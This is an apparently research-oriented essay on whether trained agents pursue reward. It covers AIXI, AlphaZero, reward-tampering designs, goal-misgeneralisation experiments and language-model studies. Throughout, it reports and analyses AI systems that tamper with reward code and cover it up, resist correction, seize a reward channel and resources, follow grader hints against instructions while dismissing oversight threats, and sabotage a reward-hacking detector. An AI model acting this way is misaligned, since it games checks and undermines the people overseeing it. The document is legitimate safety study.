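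Schemers and seekers of influence are the hardest to tell apart by such methods, because both want to be deployed and have reason to behave well in any test that might prevent it. They differ mainly in how far ahead they look. A seeker of influence might settle for a modest, harmless role, and might even reveal its motives in exchange for one. A schemer would want such a role only as a step towards something else, but it could accept the same bargain and claim the same motives.

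## Algorithms that maximise predicted reward while they act

Some algorithms contain an explicit step that predicts how much reward each possible action would lead to, then picks the action with the highest prediction. Their design shows that they are optimising for something, but they differ greatly in exactly what they predict and in how much of their behaviour comes from that step.

### AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent, developed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. At the start it knows nothing about its environment, and assumes only that some computer program could produce it. At each step k it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r, until its lifetime ends at step m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing an action in one line. In the version below, the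 brackets after each "max" or "Σ" show what it ranges over:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- Each q is a program that might be the environment. Given AIXI's actions, it outputs observations and rewards. The sum includes only programs whose output matches everything AIXI has received so far, together with the future it is considering.
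- ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the program's weight, so AIXI considers simple environments more likely.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's lifetime.
- The alternating "max" and "Σ" are the planning. AIXI averages over what it might receive after each action, assumes it will choose the best action at every later step, and works back to the best action now.

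Suppose AIXI has one step left and two programs match its history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right and 0 otherwise. Pressing the right button gives a reward of 3 if the longer program is right and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left button and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI presses left. If the right button gave 5 instead of 3, its expected reward would be 1 and AIXI would press it.

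AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Another agent may still do better in any single environment. By definition, then, AIXI is both optimal for reward and optimising for reward. It isn't optimised for reward, because no training process produced it.

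The same formula explains why AIXI would take over its reward channel if it could. Suppose a teacher presses a button to send it a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The formula adds up rewards and has no term for correct answers, so they matter only as long as they are the best way to get rewards. If AIXI has 1,000 steps left and answers half the questions correctly, it expects a total reward of 500. If it could spend 50 steps seizing the button and then press it at every remaining step, it would get 950. Even if a failed attempt left it with nothing, it would expect more reward from trying whenever the chance of success was above about 53%. It would also have reason to stop the teacher from taking the button back.

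Hutter guessed in 2012 that AIXI probably wouldn't "take drugs" (hack its reward system), because it would die and lose its later rewards. But he said it might manipulate or threaten its teacher. His reasoning about drugs applies only to hacks that shorten AIXI's life, and an agent planning over its whole lifetime would look for one that didn't.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can evaluate its formula. Researchers have built approximations, one of which learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. None of these games offers a move that changes how rewards arrive, so we can't infer from good play whether an approximation would tamper with its rewards if it could.

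### What a game-playing program's search maximises

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, comes much closer to something people can run. Before each move it simulates many possible continuations. In each simulation, it repeatedly picks the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + u(s, a)

where Q is the average value of the earlier simulations that went through that move, and u is a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, a neural network estimates the likely result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. AlphaZero uses this estimate to update Q for every move on the way there. It then plays the move it has simulated most often.

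The search therefore mostly maximises the network's estimate. Suppose the network gives 0.6 to the position after a queen sacrifice and 0 to the position after a quiet move. If the sacrifice loses by force in five moves, a shallow search will still choose it. A search deep enough to reach checkmate gets the real result of −1 from the rules of the game and chooses the quiet move. The program can often search to the end when a game is nearly over, but it can't from the opening, so its early moves depend almost entirely on the network.

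Programs of this kind maximise their chance of winning rather than things that usually go with winning, such as a large lead. In Go, they often give up territory when ahead to make the win safer and take large risks when behind, whereas a program that maximised its margin would do neither. The Go programs play this way because the result used in training recorded only who won.

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, plans in a similar way but has to learn a model of the environment, including what rewards to expect. Dreamer also learns a model, but it doesn't usually search while it acts.

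| System | Where its model comes from | What it maximises | Does it search while acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Every computable environment, weighted by simplicity | Expected total of future reward signals | Yes, through every possible future |
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game, supplied by the designers | A learned estimate of the result, or the real result where the search reaches the end | Yes |
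| MuZero | Learned from experience | Predicted rewards plus a learned estimate of what follows | Yes |
| Dreamer | Learned from experience | Predicted rewards plus a learned estimate of what follows, in imagined episodes | No, it trains a policy beforehand |

Dreamer's training process is designed to maximise predicted reward, but the network that then chooses the actions is a trained policy. As with any other trained policy, we need separate evidence to determine its goals.

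The convergence theorems guarantee that a learned estimate will eventually match the true value only if the agent explores thoroughly, which is much harder in the world than in a board game. An agent deciding whether to invent a new kind of microscope has no set of rules from which to calculate how much reward the idea would earn. It has to rely on what it has learned to value, which may be wrong in situations it has never met.

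### Judging plans by today's reward function

AlphaZero's model contains a board and pieces, but not the computer that records who won. A robot's surroundings, however, may well include the computer that calculates its reward. The robot could then evaluate a plan either by predicting the future state of those surroundings and applying its current reward function to it, or by predicting the number that the computer will send.

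These come apart for the plan "rewrite the reward program so that it always outputs 100". The room would still be untidy, so the present function gives the plan nothing. The predicted number is 100 at every step. If Θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function at time t, a robot planning at time k is adding up one of these:

- Current reward function: R(S; Θₖ) for each future state S
- Future reward channel: R(Sₜ; Θₜ) for each future time t

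The only difference is that the first robot applies the settings it has now, while the second applies whatever settings will be in place by then. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls the first approach an elegant solution. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) credits earlier versions of the idea to Schmidhuber (2007), Dewey (2011) and Orseau and Ring (2011).

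Everitt and colleagues describe a grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes a tile representing the user, the user corrects the function. Two other tiles let the agent change the settings itself. The table adds a calculation of the reward per step once the agent has finished, for a case with one diamond and two rocks.

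| How the agent judges plans | What it does | Reward it receives | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the future contents of the reward channel | Changes both settings to 1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| By its current function, knowing that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| By its current function, planning as if its later actions will follow that function too | Lets the user correct it and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

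So an agent that judges plans by its current reward function may not accept correction. The agent in the middle row leaves the settings alone, but the same reasoning leads it to protect a mistake in its reward function. The agent in the last row makes a false assumption about its future, which leaves it with no reason to avoid the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest that variants of Q-learning may naturally behave like this one. They also describe a design in which the agent treats the user's actions as evidence about the right reward function. That agent goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows that the user is trustworthy.

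These results hold only under certain conditions, for example that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the function, the agent might change it to look more cooperative. Judging plans by a fixed function also doesn't stop an agent from feeding that function false information. If the function counts diamonds in a camera image, holding a picture of diamonds up to the camera works as well as finding real ones. Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that gives an agent this sort of control over its inputs. Preventing an agent from deceiving its reward function in this way requires other design principles.

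Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent pursues the objective its designers wrote down. In a footnote, they define a reinforcement-learning agent as any agent that optimises a reward signal, and they say they are concerned only with outer alignment. Their results therefore apply to a planner built to optimise a reward signal, but don't show whether training with a policy gradient will produce one.

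### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards would try to take control of them. The agent has to work out what it is being rewarded for, and it can never rule out that it is being rewarded for causing the reward to be sent.

Their example is a box whose screen shows a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has at least two hypotheses. The reward might depend on what the box displays, or on what the camera sees. Both hypotheses predict the same reward unless something comes between the box and the camera. The agent can therefore test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.3. A reward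 of 1 rules out the first hypothesis. No observation can rule out the second, because the reward does depend on what the camera sees.

The agent risks little by running the test compared with what it might gain. Suppose it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 10%, has a million steps left and has been averaging a reward of 0.5 per step. By running the test, it loses at most one step's reward. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can raise its reward to 1 per step for the remaining steps and gain about 500,000, so the expected gain is about 50,000.

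Cohen and colleagues then argue that the agent would try to make its control as secure as possible, which takes energy and other resources. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an account of the paper from the University of Oxford, reports their conclusion that the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

The argument depends on several assumptions, and a language model trained with a policy gradient doesn't clearly meet all of them.

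| Assumption about the advanced agent | Does a policy-gradient language model meet it? |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does | Plausible for a strong model |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty, and runs experiments when the information is worth the cost | Not by design. It may plan, but nothing in the update rule makes reward the aim of its plans |
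| It has no strong bias against the hypothesis that the reward signal is its goal | Unknown |
| It can test that hypothesis cheaply | Perhaps in training. In ordinary use there is often no reward, so the test would show nothing |
| It has enough possible actions that some way of intervening probably exists | More likely with internet access and the ability to run code than in a plain chat window |
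| It can beat less capable opponents who try to stop it | Depends on how capable it is, not on how it was trained |

The biggest gap comes before any of these, in the assumption that the agent observes its rewards and infers its goal from them. A language model doesn't normally observe its rewards, so the argument applies to it only if training has led it to represent reward and plan for it anyway. Turner and his critics disagree about whether training does this.

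A planner that applies a fixed reward function doesn't learn its goal from rewards either, so the argument doesn't cover it. Cohen and colleagues discuss other ways to avoid the argument's conclusion, including agents that optimise only for the near future and agents that imitate people, and have concerns about each.

### Are policy gradients the special case?

The essayist Gwern Branwen objected that Turner's restriction to model-free policy gradients leaves out the systems that matter most, including planners such as AlphaZero. He sees model-free learning as a fallback for when you can't yet do anything smarter, and one that usually needs a great deal of experience. The strongest Go programs use search, and he expects highly capable agents to plan too.

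Turner replied that reward isn't the target even in AlphaZero, in the sense he means. The network learned its estimates from past results and could have learned to assign high value to something correlated with winning, such as capturing pieces. Searching with those estimates doesn't make reward the whole system's target. He would agree that reward was the main target if most of the system's optimisation came from searching directly on the reward signal.

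Branwen answered that the search corrects the network. With enough simulations, the search reaches the real ends of games, which reveals when capturing a piece loses the game. He compared the network to a cache, which stores earlier results so that the search doesn't repeat work, but doesn't change what the program computes.

Both descriptions seem right, but for different amounts of search. With unlimited search, AlphaZero would play for the true result whatever its network had learned. With no search, it would be a trained policy. Real programs fall in between. To measure where, you could take positions in which the network favours capturing a piece but the capture loses the game, then increase the number of simulations. If the program stops capturing, the search has changed the move that the network favoured.

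Branwen also argued that a policy gradient can produce a reward maximiser even though the algorithm does no planning. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and the better one sometimes changes. If the left lever is better at first, a simple network with no memory learns to pull it and keeps pulling it after the levers swap, until further training changes its parameters. A network that receives its past rewards as an input can learn to switch without such a change. If the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, each failure quadruples the odds that the levers have swapped. Starting from a 1% chance of a swap, it takes four failures in a row to justify switching.

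The second network changes its behaviour even with its parameters frozen, because it has learned to use reward as information. This shows that policy gradients can produce policies that follow reward. But the network receives reward as an input and can't do its task well without it. Neither condition holds in most language-model training.

Planners are also less distinct from other systems than these labels suggest. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, note that a model-free agent may build an implicit model of its environment while learning which actions yield reward. *General agents need world models* proves that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned a predictive model. Researchers have also found signs of planning inside networks trained without a planner. Having a predictive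 model makes an agent more likely to plan, but it does not make reward the agent's aim, because the agent could use the model to pursue any goal.

Branwen's objection has had mixed results as a forecast about methods. Policy gradients became the usual way of training language models with reward, which makes Turner's restricted claim more relevant. But people also turn language models into agents by telling them to make and carry out plans. These agents' goals come partly from their instructions and needn't be reward.

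### People, planning and drugs

People plan, and their brains learn from something like reward, yet most people don't spend their lives trying to stimulate their reward circuits. Many would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give them a lifetime of pleasant experiences that weren't real. Anyone who claims that planners naturally maximise reward has to explain why people behave this way.

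One explanation is that people judge imagined futures by what they have learned to value, much as AlphaZero judges positions with its network. Someone can believe that heroin would feel wonderful without wanting it, because the belief hasn't changed those learned values. One critic of Cohen's argument described a monk who predicts that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation, but declines it because it would change what he cares about. The monk is as good at forming hypotheses as the argument requires, but he doesn't plan to maximise reward.

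A researcher who had worked on dopamine and decision-making drew the opposite lesson. He thinks people do optimise for reward, but badly, by imagining a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging how rewarding each one seems. The thought of a grieving family could outweigh decades of pleasure in the machine because it is more vivid. If he is right, a more capable planner would make fewer of these mistakes and come closer to maximising reward. Others in the discussion doubted this, since plenty of intelligent people reject a life of pleasure after careful thought.

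Both accounts predict that most people will refuse the machine, so we can't use that refusal to choose between them. They differ on what would happen if people became better at planning, but we have no clean test of that.

Addiction is more informative about how learned values change. Everitt and colleagues recall experiments from the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a button to stimulate themselves until they forgot to eat and sleep. Doctors have seen similar effects in people with brain electrodes. Turner's advice to keep the reward button out of reach therefore seems to apply to planners with learned values too.

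### Choosing among a language model's answers

A language model can be part of a system that maximises reward when it answers, regardless of how the model was trained. The simplest method is *best-of-n sampling*. The system generates n answers to a question, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer.

This system optimises by design for the reward model's score, choosing among n answers. The language model that writes the answers doesn't need any information about the scoring. More elaborate versions score unfinished answers and continue the promising ones, much as AlphaZero uses a network to evaluate positions before a game ends.

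The search also selects answers that the reward model scores too high. Suppose one answer in 100 contains an impressive but false claim, and the reward model always scores such answers highest. The user sees one of them 1% of the time with a single sample, about 15% of the time with 16 samples, and about 63% of the time with 100 samples, even though the language model's parameters haven't changed.

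Best-of-n doesn't give the system AIXI's reason to tamper, because it applies a fixed reward model to answers that already exist and never predicts what a reward channel will contain in the future. If the developers remove the reward model and show users a single sample, the rate of false claims immediately drops back to 1%. A policy that had learned to make such claims through a policy gradient would keep making them without the reward model.

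## Experiments that separate reward from goal in small agents

If nobody built a target into a policy, we need an experiment to find out what it pursues. The basic experiment is a real version of Mikulik's hypothetical maze with red doors. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning.

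The experiment needs training varied enough to teach general skills, because an agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves will fail at test. It also needs a substitute target that coincides with the rewarded one in training but not at test. Even then, whether the agent learns to pursue the substitute depends on which features are easiest to learn with the given network and training algorithm.

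### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

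Counting missed coins understates the effect, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with the same training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so a weak attraction to the coin may have remained.

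The coin always sat beside a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

PPO's critic, which predicts return, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. A policy that chose actions to maximise the critic's prediction would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. So this policy was pursuing neither the coin nor the reward that its critic predicted. This can happen because PPO uses the critic to calculate updates, and the policy doesn't use it to choose actions.

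### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test with a mouse in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway.

In another maze experiment, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not succeed by learning a fixed location. The test offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. As with the red doors, the training rewards were consistent with both "reach yellow things" and "reach lines", so whether choosing the gem was a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

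The keys-and-chests task is different because the substitute was a means to the reward. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and opening one used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

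In the example from Marklund and colleagues, the designer rewarded a means by mistake, but here the reward was correct and the agent still came to value keys for their own sake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explicitly defines the substitute goal as one that rewards keys as well as chests. Pursuing that goal looks much like pursuing chests alone on most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, but it leads to long detours on most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests.

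### How much variety removes the effect

Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and more randomisation reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to train agents that went to the coin wherever it was.

The maze agents needed much more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained separate agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region at the top right, using larger and larger regions. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the top right still brings the mouse close to the cheese when the region is small, and so keeps earning reward.

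An agent can learn a substitute goal even when its training data include evidence against it. In one of Shah and colleagues' tasks, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no reward. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present and shields are worth collecting. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. In training it had been rewarded only for apples, but collecting shields had worked well enough. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, didn't have this problem.

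These fixes all depended on knowing what to vary. Shah and colleagues also point out that researchers deliberately built many of the examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

### An agent that could see its reward

The CoinRun and maze agents saw only a picture of the game, so they had no concept of reward to pursue. The tests show that these agents weren't reliably pursuing what their designers rewarded, but can't show what an agent that understood reward would do.

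Shah and colleagues describe one agent that did receive its past reward as an input. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the right order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

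Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing reward-seeking directly, and the agent didn't seek reward. The earlier network with two levers learned to act on its rewards because it couldn't do its task otherwise. In this experiment, copying the partner was usually enough, so training may have done little to connect the reward input with the choice of where to go. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent understood it was losing reward and preferred to follow its partner.

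"Follow the partner" is only one description of what the agent pursued, and "stay near the partner" would fit much of the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues accept this. They define a goal as a task that the behaviour can be viewed as solving, whether or not the network represents that task.

Langosco and colleagues tried to make it less subjective to judge whether an agent is pursuing a goal. Given a path through a grid, their method estimates how likely it is that the path came from an agent heading for some square, rather than from a device reacting to whatever is in front of it. The estimate was over 99.9% for a path that went efficiently to the wrong square, and about 7% for one that mostly wandered at random. However, the researchers had scripted these paths, and the method becomes impractical in complex environments. A high estimate also shows only that some goal explains the path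 well, and several different goals might do so.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Later work moved from showing that agents can learn the wrong goal to predicting which goal they will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then trained most of the agents on a second object, and tested every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

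These agents never faced a choice between objects in training, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young calculated a single score for each object for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result. That result came from one pair of objects, so it was not strong evidence of a general preference for colour.

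Goals learned in the first stage also persisted through the second, even when the second stage didn't reward them. If both objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new. The small policy with one weight for red and one for doors shows how this can happen. Suppose earlier training has raised w_red to 4.6, so that the policy approaches anything red 99% of the time. A rewarded approach to a red door now raises w_door by only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for an untrained policy. Brown and Young's method for predicting an agent's preferences similarly simulates how a few such variables change throughout training.

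Swapping the order of the two training stages could significantly change what an agent ended up pursuing. Knowing the reward from the last stage is therefore not enough to predict an agent's goal, even when training on that reward succeeds.

### Editing the pull towards cheese

The same behaviour can fit several goals, so researchers have looked for goals inside the networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During that network's training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze.

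In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divided, this network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork partly predicted which way it went. It was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for how far it had to walk. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

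About halfway through the network, its activations (the numbers it computes from each picture) form 128 grids, called channels. In 11 of them, high values marked the location of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values from another maze. This changed the network's favoured move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

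The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value. This often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese, but it didn't work everywhere and was less effective far from the usual route to the top right. Editing all 11 channels helped slightly. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

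In another experiment, researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activations while it ran. This made the mouse it controlled much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding the difference instead had no effect.

These edits are better evidence about goals than behaviour alone, because they show that the network's choices depend on an internal record of where the cheese is. But they may change that record rather than how strongly the network is drawn to cheese. Subtracting the difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Similarly, a hungry person convinced that the fridge was in the garage would walk to the garage with the same appetite as before. The edits also don't show that the network predicts the results of its moves, since a simple rule for steering towards the recorded location could respond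 to them in the same way.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for planning in a network that plays this game well. The network's designers gave it no search procedure or model of the game, though its architecture lets it do several rounds of computation before each move.

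Before calling this planning, Bush and colleagues required evidence that the network formed plans, evaluated them by their consequences, and acted on them.

They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's activations. For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

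The routes also changed as the network computed. In one example, the network began with an obvious route, dropped it when it proved impossible, and built a longer one. It extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, working on several at once. When Bush and colleagues altered the plans inside the network, the agent's behaviour changed. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to play better when given extra time to compute.

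Of the small-agent experiments here, this is the best evidence that a trained policy is optimising for something. The network selects moves by what they will lead to, which is more than the maze study could establish. The experiment also shows that a policy can plan even if its training method was model-free. It is less certain what the plans are ultimately for. They concern boxes and targets, but getting boxes onto targets also solves the level and earns the reward. To separate these possible goals, someone would have to test the network where they no longer coincide, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.

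### How the form of the reward changes the policy

All the experiments so far test what an agent pursues. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, ask which known algorithm an agent's decisions most resemble. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to guess a hidden target. Before answering, the model can call tools that give unreliable clues. Each call reduces the reward for a correct answer.

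Because the task is small, a computer can calculate the optimal policy exactly by considering every possible sequence of tool calls. A simpler rule considers only whether one more call would improve the answer. Suppose there are two possible targets, one with a probability of 70%, and two tools that are each right 65% of the time. One clue against the favourite isn't enough to change the best guess, so an agent following the simpler rule answers at once and is right 70% of the time. Two clues against the favourite would change the guess. If each call reduces the reward by a small enough amount, the optimal policy is therefore to make one call, then a second if the first clue is against the favourite. An agent following this policy is right about 74% of the time and earns more reward on average.

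Models rewarded only for the final answer behaved most like the full planner, while models rewarded for immediate progress at each step behaved most like the one-step rule. But when Wu and colleagues built the step-by-step rewards with potential-based shaping, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, the models again behaved most like the full planner.

Wu and colleagues also varied how much credit an action got for progress made later. The best policy for their step reward was the one-step rule when later progress got no credit and the full planner when it got full credit. The trained models switched from resembling the rule to resembling the planner when later progress counted for between 50% and 70%, about where the reward began to favour the planner's choices in most test situations.

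In this task, the theory of optimal policies predicted well what training produced. That supports a claim about what the models are close to optimal for on new tasks of the same kind, but it doesn't establish how they choose. Wu and colleagues compared each model with only a few candidate algorithms, and they say that the closest match doesn't identify a unique algorithm inside the network. The models' internal estimates of the hidden target were about equally accurate under the different rewards, so the rewards seem to have changed how the models used information more than how they gathered it.

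The same pattern appeared when Wu and colleagues trained a small pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on a version of the task written in ordinary language. It persisted when they reworded the tool descriptions. Performance collapsed when they shuffled the descriptions among the tools, which suggests that the model was using what the descriptions meant. However, the descriptions still stated each tool's reliability as a number, and the model could choose only from a fixed list of actions.

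## Experiments on whether language models follow the grader

Langosco and colleagues found out what their agents pursued by moving the coin. To run a similar test on a language model, researchers have to change what the model believes about its grader. A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers will behave identically if both believe that the grader rewards what the developers want. The first experiments tested this more directly by giving a model the chance to change its own reward.

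### Rewriting the reward function

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model that learns minor ways of gaming its tasks will go on to tamper with its reward. They trained a version of the company's model Claude on a series of tasks that it could game for reward. At first it earned reward for echoing a user's political views, and later for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the final task, which it hadn't trained on, it could see and edit the code that calculated its reward.

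The trained model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%. In seven of the 45, it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A model that hadn't gone through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. Turner cites the study to support his prediction about trained policies, but gives the figure as 8 in 33,000, or about 0.02%. Eight is close to the number of cover-ups, but less than a fifth of the number of reward changes. His conclusion still holds with the correct figure, because a model that cared mainly about reward would presumably have tampered far more often.

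We can't infer much about motive even from the 45 cases. In one published transcript, the reward function always returned −10, and the model rewrote it to return 15, then told the user what it had done. A reader who rated several transcripts judged another edit probably benign, though its motive was highly confused.

Anthropic then studied cheating in more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) first taught a model about some ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's actual training where those cheats worked. One cheat made the program exit early with a code that the test software treated as success.

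The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs. Neither a narrow habit of exiting early nor a simple desire for high scores can explain this. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its original training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour.

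### A hint about reward in the prompt

OpenAI found that, during some of their reinforcement learning, its models reasoned more and more about how their tasks were graded. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* grew out of a related observation about o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Researchers noticed that o3 mentioned safety tests more often as training continued, and at first supposed that it was checking whether a scenario was real. But it often recognised a safety test, reasoned about it at length and chose the bad action anyway. Its reasoning seemed to be about what the grader would reward.

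The researchers therefore built a task with no story that could be real or fake. A tag in the prompt suggests that an odd number will earn more reward, which conflicts with the instructions. They compared the released o3 with two *checkpoints*, versions saved partway through training. Both came from reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training.

The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released model, however the researchers phrased the instructions. It didn't follow the hint when they relabelled the reward as something undesirable, such as a cost or a loss, so it wasn't just copying whatever the tag mentioned. When the researchers wrote the hint in brainfuck, a programming language known for being hard to read, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.

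A model could also read a hint about reward as a hint about what the user really wants. To address this, the researchers told the model, more and more emphatically, that they didn't want it to follow the hint. The late checkpoint still followed it some of the time. It also did so after being warned that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed, in some cases having reasoned that the threat was a bluff.

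These results are good evidence that training made the model more drawn to anything labelled as reward, but weaker evidence that it expected to receive any. The post warns that a model told that odd numbers lead to shutdown can't be assumed to act as if that were true.

Højmark and colleagues ran a more controlled version, adding a note to short coding tasks which stated that the grader preferred one style of code and another party preferred the opposite style. In half the cases they swapped the preferences. Both the early and late o3 checkpoints favoured the grader's preferred style, but the late one did so no more strongly than the early one, and often less. The results also depended on where in the prompt the note appeared. The models often ignored the note unless they were explicitly asked to consider it.

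Models can also recognise such a note as a test. One model chose the users' style because it expected graders to reward siding with users. This is reward-seeking, but the test would count it as loyalty to users.

Højmark and colleagues conclude that notes in the prompt can detect reward-seeking but can't rank models by it, partly because this method didn't show the increase they expected and their other method did. That is a weak reason to prefer the other method, since it means choosing a measure because it gives the expected answer. A better reason is that models may recognise the test.

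### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The other method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, changes the model's beliefs before the test begins. Researchers train the model further on invented articles, memos, transcripts and textbooks, all written as though some claim were true. The test prompt then doesn't need to mention the grader, so it states no conflict that could make the model suspicious.

Suppose the documents describe OpenAI's graders as preferring Python's list comprehensions to for-loops, a longer way of building the same list. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that users want them. Højmark and colleagues saw this problem in early experiments. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions. The model wrote comprehensions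 because it concluded that leadership would want to obey the law.

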